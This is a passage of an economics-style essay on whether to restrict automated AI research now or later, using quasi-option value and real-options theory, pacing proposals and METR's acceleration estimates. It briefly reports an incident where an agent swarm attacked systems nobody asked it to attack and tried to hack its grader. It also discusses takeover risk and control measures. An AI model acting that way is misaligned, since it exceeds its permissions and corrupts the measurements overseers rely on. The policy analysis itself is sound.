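# Quasi-option value and irreversibility in the timing of restrictions on automated AI research

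## The choice: restrict automated AI research now, later or not at all

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, so that each generation of models speeds up the development of the next. People in the industry call the full version recursive self-improvement. A government that fears where this leads can restrict it with rules that slow, cap or stop it for a time. It is hard to decide when to do so because nobody yet knows how dangerous the process is. Much may become clearer over the next year or two, but by then it could be too late for a restriction to work, or it could turn out that none was ever needed.

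Economists have studied decisions of this form since 1974. When an act is irreversible and more information will arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits, called quasi-option value. The theory is awkward to apply to automated AI research because irreversibility is a reason both for and against restriction. Uncontrolled acceleration might end in an irrecoverable disaster, while a restriction might cause a country to permanently lose its technical lead, its researchers or its investment.

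### How far the automation has gone

Scientific American reported figures from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, showing that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. The figures also show that its engineers' quarterly code output has grown about eightfold within a few years. Code output is an imperfect measure of AI progress, because a company can ship eight times the code without improving its models eight times as fast. Anthropic also said that it had not reached recursive self-improvement.

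METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team into Anthropic to find out whether the company's models were improving faster. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, the team reviewed internal performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives a central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The baseline for the earlier pace runs from March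 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, although AP (2026) reported the result as twice the speed of a year before.

The estimated doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Every version gives some speed-up, but a year's worth of progress at the old rate would take about eleven months at 1.1 times and about four months at 2.9 times. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

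The team saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

AI research is not yet fully automated. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that AI models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding but may soon be able to, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, defines a milestone called the Automated Coder as AI that automates software engineering so fully that companies would rather fire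 all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The group's *How to pace the US frontier*, which came out in the summer, before METR's assessment, gives team members' median dates for the milestone, ranging from 2027 to 2030.

### What the advocates of pacing propose

The current policy term is "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the frontier of AI capability without ending its development. The term took hold on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed. The count passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200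 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and was 1,324 when Willison wrote about the letter at the start of August.

The signatories asked only for the means to slow down if it became necessary. They also acknowledged that no single company could hold back alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dean W. Ball, who signed, said that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

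Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small. Amodei's worry was that within 6 to 12 months a swarm equally misaligned but more capable could take over much of the internet. The plan had three steps:

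- each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, which Anthropic committed to at once;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five elements for a law. Companies would assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators who work inside the company. The other two elements are pacing and a set of speed limits meant to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The speed limits bear most directly on automated AI research. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The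 Straits Times reported that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait for itself and said it might lengthen it. The company also delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of development, from November to January at the earliest.

By then, the AI Futures Project had published the most detailed list of options, with four for the US government roughly in order of difficulty.

The simplest restriction is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for internal use. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve existing models to customers. The group treats this as a stopgap. Companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and human engineers would keep making the existing models cheaper to run.

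A softer rule sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, so the group would instead have them enforce publication of all research done with the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would bear the whole cost and hand the results to its competitors.

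Another option is to limit which models may do the research. Companies could use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This is the same kind of rule as Amodei's waiting period, but several times longer. Anthropic's own 14 days are about a twentieth of nine months. Such a lag slows progress most if AI would otherwise improve itself very fast, so someone who doubts that it will can accept the rule and expect to lose little.

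The last option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance that its operations lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the company to stay under, say, 1% a month. That figure comes from a hypothetical scenario about the takeoff period, the time from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the scenario, takeoff at full speed would last a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The ceiling could lower that chance to around 40% while the US stayed ahead of China, which is roughly 1% per company per month across three companies. The group calls this enormously high, and compares it with the one-in-a-billion limit per flight-hour that US aviation regulators set for catastrophic failures. It prefers the risk ceiling to the other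 options if a government can run it well, but doubts that this would be easy, since companies would pressure the assessors and a hostile government could use their judgments to punish a firm it disliked.

### Who is for it and who is against

Support among industry leaders is broad but loose. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its direction. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also for continuing to build smarter AI. Hardly any of these leaders want development to stop. Amodei calls a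 pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. This is a serious objection to audits and paperwork, but a weaker one to a waiting period, since only a developer with a frontier model has anything to hold back. VandeHei and Allen contrast Sacks's argument with the view of safety advocates that small models are dangerous too, particularly ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. That view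 probably sharpens the dispute, because rules broad enough to cover such models would apply to the firms Sacks has in mind.

Other critics share the worry about AI but distrust the people proposing the remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the legal proposals but considers Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate. Another objection is that a restriction in one country lets a rival overtake it. The strength of this objection depends on how large the lead over China is.

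The US government has mostly declined to choose among these options. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings in mid-September as meeting political intransigence, and there was still no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### The shape of the decision

A government can restrict automated AI research now, wait and restrict it later if the evidence gets worse, or not restrict it at all. Even people who agree about the danger disagree about which to choose. Everyone at the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be right at about the Automated Coder milestone, and everyone favours trying a moderate version immediately. Some of them think starting aggressive pacing today is clearly good in expectation, while others think it is neutral or weakly good. They disagree partly because they have different forecasts of when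 the milestone will arrive. They also see a risk in planning to restrict later, because a government might change its mind in the meantime, or agree that AI has reached the milestone only after it has passed more dangerous ones.

"Good in expectation" has an exact meaning. The expected value of an act is the sum, over everything that might follow from it, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its value:

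EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A 10% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected value of minus $100. Weighing outcomes this way lets a small chance of something terrible outweigh a large chance of something mildly good, which is why people who put the risk from AI at only a few percent may still take it seriously. But this requires probabilities, and those for AI takeover are judgments that can't be checked against past cases.

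Most people would rather have a benefit now than later, so economists discount a benefit v that arrives in t years by dividing it by (1 + d)ᵗ, where d is the yearly discount rate. At 3%, $100 in ten years is worth about $74 today. Discounting also distinguishes a delay from a permanent loss. At the same rate, a benefit of $1 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth about $33 today. Delaying the whole stream by a year costs a little under $1, while losing it costs the full $33.

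The simple cost of delay is the loss that waiting causes even if nothing is permanently lost. For a restriction, it is mainly the good that AI would have done sooner. This loss can be large, and for some people it is final. Amodei mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

An act is irreversible to the degree that its effects are impossible, difficult or expensive to undo. Someone who dislikes the colour of a wall can repaint it, and someone who regrets buying a house can resell it and lose the fees, but nobody can bring back an extinct species. Legislators can repeal a restriction quickly, but that would not by itself restore a lost lead or bring back researchers who had moved abroad. On acceleration, the AI Futures Project wants risk assessments to look forward, because assessment after the event is useless when a single failure is irreversible.

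A house purchase shows how irreversibility changes the calculation. A couple moves to a new town for a job with a six-month trial period and finds a house. If the job lasts, buying the house now is worth $20,000 more to them than renting. If it doesn't, they will have to sell and will lose $15,000 in fees and taxes. They put the chance that the job lasts at 60%, so the expected value of buying now is 0.6 × $20,000 − 0.4 × $15,000, or $6,000. That is better than never buying. But they can also rent for six months and buy only if the job lasts. If the delay reduces the benefit by $4,000, the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × $16,000, or $9,600. Waiting is better than buying now because they will know whether the job lasts before they buy, which removes the risk of losing $15,000.

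The advantage of waiting depends on the house still being available. If another buyer may take it during those six months, and the couple would not want any other, they can also lose something irreversibly by waiting. If they think the chance of losing the house is above 37.5%, the expected value of waiting is below $6,000 and they do better to buy at once.

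## Quasi-option value: what the chance to learn adds to waiting

Suppose the couple in the house example would know no more about the job after six months than they do today. They would still buy then, with an expected value of 0.6 × $16,000 − 0.4 × $15,000, or $3,600, but buying at once would be better, with an expected value of $6,000. The chance to learn raises the value of renting first from $3,600 to $9,600, and that increase of $6,000 is the quasi-option value.

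### Wild land and a ring road

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher objected that studies of pollution mostly treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. They found that in certain important cases, accounting for the uncertainty lowers the net benefits of an activity that harms the environment, so an efficient policy will usually restrict the activity to some extent.

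Their example was a tract of wild land that someone can develop now, later or never. Development is irreversible. The benefits of keeping the land wild are uncertain, because a plant growing there might be medically valuable or worthless, and research will gradually show which.

Cost-benefit analysts usually replace the uncertain benefit with its average and then compare the totals. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he and generations of colleagues have done this. But an owner who has kept the land wild can respond to what the research finds, leaving the land alone if the plant is valuable and developing it if the plant is worthless. An owner who has already developed no longer has that choice. Averaging at the start leaves out this advantage of keeping the land wild, and so biases the comparison toward development.

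In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Claude Henry came to the same conclusion about a planned highway around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions more often than they should. He called this the irreversibility effect. It holds even for risk-neutral planners, who judge a gamble by its expected value alone.

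### The exact definition

W. Michael Hanemann formalized the idea, and *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) applies his formulation to the wild land. The model has two periods. In the first, the decision-maker develops either the whole tract (d = 1) or none of it (d = 0). Development is permanent, but if she leaves the tract undeveloped, she chooses again in the second period.

She knows the first-period benefits, B₁, but the second-period benefits, B₂, depend on something she doesn't yet know, θ, such as the value of a species that lives on the land. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that she will learn the same amount about θ whether or not she develops. That suits research on wild plants, but it is a strong assumption for AI, where people may learn some facts only by building and using the systems.

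If she will learn nothing before the second period, the value of not developing now is

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

where E stands for the expected value and "max" for the larger of the two quantities in the braces. She averages the benefits of staying wild, averages the benefits of developing later, and takes whichever average is higher.

If she will learn θ before she has to choose again, the value of not developing now is

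V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Here she takes the better choice for each possible θ, and the averaging comes afterwards. Hanemann's definition is the difference between the two:

quasi-option value = V̂(0) − V*(0)

Developing now has the same value in both cases, V̂(1) = V*(1), because development is irreversible and so leaves her nothing to choose when the news comes.

The quasi-option value cannot be negative. For any θ, the better of two choices is worth at least as much as either of them, so its average over all possible values of θ is at least as high as the average from either always staying wild or always developing. This follows from Jensen's inequality. Less formally, someone who receives news can always ignore it, so free news can't make her worse off. If the research costs money, she has to subtract that. The value is above zero whenever there is a real chance of news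 that would change her choice for the better.

The proof doesn't assume risk aversion. Both formulas only average the benefits, so a risk-neutral decision-maker has as much reason to care about quasi-option value as a risk-averse one.

### Permitting full automation: an example in numbers

Suppose a government is deciding whether to permit the full automation of AI research, and that it could not effectively withdraw permission later. The numbers here are invented, in arbitrary units. Permission is worth +100 if full automation is safe, which has a probability of 0.8, and −300 if it is dangerous, which has a probability of 0.2. On average, permitting it now is worth

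0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

The government can instead wait a year. Waiting loses 5, whatever the government does afterwards, because the benefits of faster research arrive later. If it then keeps the restriction, there is no further gain or loss.

If the government learns nothing by waiting a year, it faces the same gamble then. It would still take the gamble, since 20 is better than nothing, but the delay would leave it with 20 − 5 = 15 instead of 20, so it should permit automation now.

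With perfect learning, it finds out within the year whether automation is safe. It gives permission if so and keeps the restriction if not:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 5 = 75

Now it should wait, because 75 is far better than 20. The quasi-option value is 75 − 15 = 60.

The 60 is the 20% chance of danger multiplied by the loss of 300 that the government avoids. It excludes the loss from delay, which the government bears whether or not it learns anything. Quasi-option value therefore measures only what learning adds to waiting, and anyone who uses it still has to account for the loss from delay separately.

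Quasi-option value can be treated as an imaginary tax on the irreversible act, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value*. An official who ignores learning compares 20 for permitting with 15 for waiting, and permits. If she subtracts a tax of 60 from the value of permitting, she compares −40 with 15 and waits. The gap is then 55, the same as in the full calculation, which compares 20 for permitting with 75 for waiting.

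Quasi-option value depends on the probability of danger but doesn't always rise with it. It peaks at 75 when the probability is 25%, where the expected value of permitting is zero and the government is indifferent between permitting and refusing. At a probability of 50%, it falls to 50. The government would then refuse permission on present evidence, and it gains from learning because it may discover that automation is safe. Someone who already favours a restriction therefore also has reason to value research that could show it to be unnecessary.

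Waiting also looks very attractive in this example. With a delay cost of 5, the government should wait whenever the probability of danger is above one in sixty. The threshold is this low in large part because the example assumes that a single year will settle the question for certain, which nobody should expect of AI.

Fisher and Hanemann applied partly realistic figures to a wild relative of corn that botanists had found in Mexico's Sierra de Manantlán. Unlike ordinary corn, it grows back every year, and a hybrid might spare farmers the cost of replanting. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any such benefit. The expected future benefit of development was $3.111 billion, about four times the $0.763 billion from preservation, but the quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion. Development should therefore go ahead at once only if its immediate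 benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion, whereas an analyst who ignored learning would accept any positive margin.

The few estimates from real decisions differ on whether the effect is large. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the effect justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. It also describes a survey of only 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation respondents wanted for committing immediately, instead of spending another year learning, was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result clearly applies to AI.

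### Risk aversion and the value of information

Arrow and Fisher put "quasi" in the name because economists already used "option value" for the extra value people attach to keeping a good available when they aren't sure they will want it, a concept Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964. For example, a city-dweller might pay every year to keep a distant national park open, though she may never go. According to Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), later research traced this value to risk aversion, the preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average payoff.

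This older option value is the most a person would pay in advance to keep the good available, minus the average benefit she expects from it. It doesn't depend on her learning anything before a later choice. Bishop (1982) argued that for a risk-averse person it can be positive, negative or zero. It can be negative because paying in advance may protect her against one risk but expose her to another. If she loses her job, for example, she has already paid for a park she can't afford to visit. A government that simply dreads a catastrophe may have good reason to restrict automated AI research, but that reason is separate from quasi-option value and would remain even if nobody learned anything more.

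The value of information in the whole decision problem is more closely related to quasi-option value. It is what the decision-maker gains from learning if she can choose the best option from the start, whether or not she will learn. In the running example, her best choice with learning is to wait, which yields 75, and her best choice without learning is to permit now, which yields 20. The value of information is therefore 55, while the quasi-option value is 60. They differ by 5 because quasi-option value compares waiting and learning with waiting and not learning, even though a government that expected to learn nothing would not have waited.

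Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information. They are equal when the government would wait in any case. The table varies the running example to show how much the two can differ, assuming perfect learning throughout.

| Case | Chance of danger | Cost of delay | Permit now | Wait, no learning | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Value of information | Better choice |
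|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 20% | 5 | 20 | 15 | 75 | 60 | 55 | Wait |
| Danger more likely | 30% | 5 | −20 | −5 | 65 | 70 | 70 | Wait |
| Danger very unlikely | 1% | 5 | 96 | 91 | 94 | 3 | 0 | Permit now |
| Delay very costly | 20% | 70 | 20 | −50 | 10 | 60 | 0 | Permit now |

When the losses from delay are very large, the government will permit automation before the information arrives, so the information is worth nothing to it. The quasi-option value is still 60, because it measures what the government would gain from learning if it waited.

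Economists use these terms inconsistently. Many drop the "quasi", and a related value from the theory of investment, developed by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is also called option value. Even "quasi-option value" has more than one meaning. The OECD chapter's preferred definition is the value of waiting minus the value of the best immediate choice, which would give 55 in the running example. To interpret a positive "option value" in a policy document, a reader needs to know what the writer subtracted from what.

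### When learning adds nothing

If a year's delay brings no new information, the quasi-option value is zero and the government loses 5. Uncertainty, however deep, is a reason to wait only if it will shrink during the delay. This matters for AI because people often cite ignorance alone as a reason to wait.

Not all new information counts. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, points out that if the decision-maker cannot discover that her first choice was wrong, the prospect of learning should not affect it. In the running example, the government would change its mind only if the probability of danger rose above 25%. Suppose a year of research will move its estimate from 20% to either 16% or 24%, with equal chances. Permitting would still be worth 36 at 16% and 4 at 24%, so the government would permit either way, and the quasi-option value is zero.

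A stronger test could be valuable without being perfect. Suppose it will move the estimate to either 0% or 40%, again with equal chances. At 40%, permitting is worth −60 on average, so the government refuses. The test gives the government a 50% chance of avoiding an expected loss of 60, so its quasi-option value is 30, half that of perfect learning.

The same reasoning applies to METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. Another year of measurement would narrow the estimate's wide range, but this would have quasi-option value for the decision on a restriction only if a government would permit full automation at one end of the range and refuse it at the other. A government that waits should be able to say which findings would change its mind.

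### When the act can be cheaply undone

In the 1970s, Fisher and his colleague John Krutilla argued that irreversibility matters. Fisher (2000) recalls in *Reflections on Irreversibility* that some economists replied that everything is irreversible, because time doesn't run backwards, while others replied that nothing is, because people can undo or replace almost anything with enough money and technique.

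Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, reply that what matters is how readily people can alter the consequences. Their clearest example is the geysers of Yellowstone, which could instead supply geothermal power. Legislators could repeal the law that protects the park, but if power stations drained the underground pressure and the geysers stopped, nobody could restart them.

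Suppose, then, that the government in the running example could withdraw its permission after a year, and that this would limit the harm from dangerous automation to 10 instead of 300. Permitting now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10, or 78, more than the 75 from waiting. The quasi-option value is still 60 by Hanemann's formula. But a government that has already given permission can now benefit from learning too, which raises the value of permitting from 20 to 78, a gain of 58. Only the remaining 2 counts in favour of waiting, which is less than the 5 lost through delay.

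The two choices are equally good when the harm that remains after withdrawal is 25, about a twelfth of the original 300. In this example, permitting first and correcting later is therefore better only if the government can prevent or repair more than nine tenths of the harm. That requirement would be less strict if danger were less likely or if delay caused a larger loss.

### Partial restrictions

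The analysis so far has assumed that the government must permit everything or nothing. Actual proposals include rules in between, such as limits on the share of computing power that companies may use to make models more capable. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need changing when the decision-maker can choose any level of development.

When development can be partial, the imaginary tax and the gain from learning are no longer the same number, because the tax has to correct the decision about the next acre, while the gain concerns the land as a whole. Graham-Tomasi nevertheless proved, for a two-period model of this kind, that someone who expects to learn the truth never develops more at the start than someone who doesn't. She develops strictly less if she might learn something that would make her want some of the land back.

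In more general models, the prospect of learning can favour either more or less development. Keeping options open usually means giving something up, and Graham-Tomasi notes that the extra value of the information has to outweigh that loss. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. For automated AI research, the prospect of learning is therefore a reason to lean toward the more cautious of two partial rules, but a weaker reason than the all-or-nothing example suggests.

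### Why a positive value does not settle the matter

The quasi-option value is never negative, and a positive value does not by itself justify waiting. In the table's case with a very large loss from delay, learning adds 60 to the value of waiting, but waiting is still worth only 10, while permitting now is worth 20.

The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which in this case is 10 − 20, or −10. They also quoted the original paper, in which Arrow and Fisher wrote that an irreversible act may still be the right one. Irreversibility lowers the act's benefits, and one then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs as usual.

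Under the exact rule in Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), acting now is best only if its advantage over never acting is greater than the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. The simple option value is Traeger's term for the value of being able to act later even if no news arrives.

In one of his examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Its expected value today is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. Suppose people value next period's benefits at 60% of today's. The simple option value is then 0.6. Learning before investing would avoid a 50% chance of wasting 1, which is worth 0.5 next period and 0.3 today. This 0.3 is the quasi-option value. The two option values add up to 0.9, which is less than the 1 expected from investing today, so it is better to invest at once even though the quasi-option value is positive. Waiting would be better if people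 valued next period's benefits at more than two thirds of today's.

For a restriction on automated AI research, the loss from delay has to include both the benefits that arrive late and anything the delay might permanently forfeit, such as a national lead. The 5 in the running example covers only the late benefits.

Analysts also risk counting the same gain twice. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value isn't a separate benefit that an analyst can estimate on its own and add to the others. In a later passage that the OECD quotes, Freeman and his co-authors call it a benefit of better decision-making, and note that someone who already knows how to plan for learning has no reason to calculate it. An official who has compared 75 with 20 has already counted the 60. If she then adds it to the 75 as a further argument for a restriction, she makes waiting look almost twice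 as good as it is.

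## Real options: the investment threshold, and which choice counts as the investment

A firm that builds a steel plant and then regrets it recovers little of the money, because the plant can make only steel. Economists call such a cost sunk. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, compares the freedom to postpone a sunk investment with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Economists call this freedom a real option because it concerns a real asset, such as a factory or a mine. Investing uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value among the costs of investing.

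Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100, so building it now brings an expected profit of $300. But the firm can also wait a year and build only if the price rises. This gives it a 50% chance of an $850 profit next year, and that chance is worth $386 today. The $86 difference is the real option value, which is the net gain from being able to postpone the decision instead of having to build now or never.

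If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the first-year sales lost by waiting would outweigh the loss it might avoid. At the original cost of $800, it should build at once if the chance of a price rise were above 88%.

### The threshold

The widget firm learns everything after one year, whereas the value of most projects keeps changing. The economists McDonald and Siegel solved this harder problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982). In the version that Pindyck presents, a firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. The firm can always see V, but V moves at random, and the firm never knows where it will go next. It should invest once V reaches the threshold

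V* = I × β/(β − 1)

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V. The payout rate, δ, is the finished project's yearly income as a share of its value. The firm gives up this income while it waits. If δ is positive, β is greater than 1 and the threshold is above the cost.

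The formula comes from comparing the option's value with the profit from investing. While the firm waits, its option is worth aV^β, where a is a constant. At the threshold, this value must equal the profit from investing, V* − I. A small change in V must also change the option's value and the profit by the same amount, or the firm could do better by investing a little earlier or later. These two conditions determine a and V*.

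Suppose the interest and payout rates are both 4%. At 20% volatility, β is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2), or 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. A project that costs $100 million and is worth $150 million would bring a profit of $50 million if the firm invested today, but the option to wait is worth $56.25 million. At 40% volatility, β falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost. The table gives the threshold as a multiple of the cost, with the interest rate at 4% throughout.

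| Volatility | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Pindyck calls volatilities of 20% or 30% conservative for many projects, so an ordinary firm may be right to turn down investments that look very profitable. But doubling the payout rate cuts the required margin by more than half at every volatility in the table. If waiting is costly enough, the usual rule of investing whenever value exceeds cost applies again.

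Nobody can use the formula to calculate a threshold for automated AI research, because society's stake in it has no market value and so no volatility to measure. A firm can lose at most what it invested, whereas the harm from dangerous automation could far exceed the amount invested. The model also assumes that news about V arrives whether or not the firm invests. The effects probably still run in the same direction, so that uncertainty that will shrink with time raises the standard an irreversible act should meet, and losses from delay lower it.

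### Why only bad news counts

Higher volatility makes both large gains and large losses more likely, but only the losses give a firm a reason to wait. Ben Bernanke derived this result in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), using a model where news about a project keeps arriving. In his model, a firm should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will reveal the investment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

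In the running example, delay costs 5, and there is a 20% chance that permitting full automation would turn out to be a mistake costing 300. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 300 = 60, so the government should wait, and it gains 55 by doing so. Now suppose safe automation is worth 1,000 instead of 100. Permitting now is worth 740 and waiting is worth 795, so the gain from waiting is still 55.

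Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, explains why good news does not affect the investment threshold. A firm that invests today and a firm that waits for good news both collect the profits once it arrives. Their outcomes differ only before the good news arrives, or if it never does.

The benefits still matter because a delay could lose some of them. If automation were worth ten times as much, a year's delay might also lose ten times as much, which would be 50, and the gain from waiting would fall to 10. The common argument that AI's benefits are too great to postpone therefore depends on how much of them a delay would lose.

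A government that would otherwise permanently refuse to allow automation also has a reason to wait, because good news might show that automation is safe.

### The relation to quasi-option value

Real option value is close to quasi-option value, and Fisher argued that the two were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they differ, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the general relation. When acting now has a positive expected value but waiting is better still,

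real option value = quasi-option value + simple option value − net present value

The simple option value is the value of being able to act later if nothing is learned in the meantime, and the net present value is the value of acting now rather than never. In the running example, the quasi-option value is 60, the simple option value is 15, and the net present value of permitting now is 20, so the real option value is 60 + 15 − 20 = 55. Calculating it directly also gives 55, because the government gets 75 if it can wait and 20 if it must choose between now and never.

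When it is best to act at once, the real option value is zero, but the quasi-option value can still be positive. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing. If people value next period's benefits at 60% of today's, its real option value is zero and its quasi-option value is 0.3. Traeger considers real option value the more straightforward guide to a decision, because the decision-maker should wait whenever it is positive. Quasi-option value is more useful for measuring how much of the case for waiting comes from learning.

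### The case for waiting to regulate

The factory is clearly the investment in Pindyck's example, but in AI policy people disagree about which act counts as the investment, and they draw opposite conclusions from the same theory.

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, treats passing an AI bill as the investment. The argument needs four premises:

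1. A government that doesn't regulate now can still do so later.
2. It will know more by then about where the problems are.
3. A law that turns out to be a mistake is hard to undo.
4. Waiting does little harm, because governments already have tools to deal with AI. Rinehart counts more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents at the federal level alone, besides consumer protection and product recall powers.

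Rinehart concludes that regulators should usually hold their authority in reserve. But Rinehart assumes, without arguing for it, that laws are hard to undo. The option argument fails if they are easy to undo, because a legislature could then pass a law, see how it worked and decide whether to keep it.

The essay is mainly about premature state laws and the ordinary harms of AI products, where its argument is fairly strong. The argument is weaker for automated AI research, which happens inside companies, because recall powers apply to products that customers already have. Rinehart says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risk. That can be right only if a government that detects the danger still has time to act.

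Rinehart supports the argument by quoting the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who describe the decision as "a choice between adopting now or deferring the decision until later". They were writing about adopting new technology, so their remark fits the case for postponing automation at least as well.

Rinehart acknowledges that keeping a regulatory option open also has a downside for companies, which don't know what rules they will face. Pindyck argues that stable and credible policy may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives. A government that keeps saying it may regulate later could therefore discourage some of the investment it hoped to protect by waiting.

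### The case for waiting to automate

The opposite argument treats the acceleration of AI research as the investment. Its premises are about the technology:

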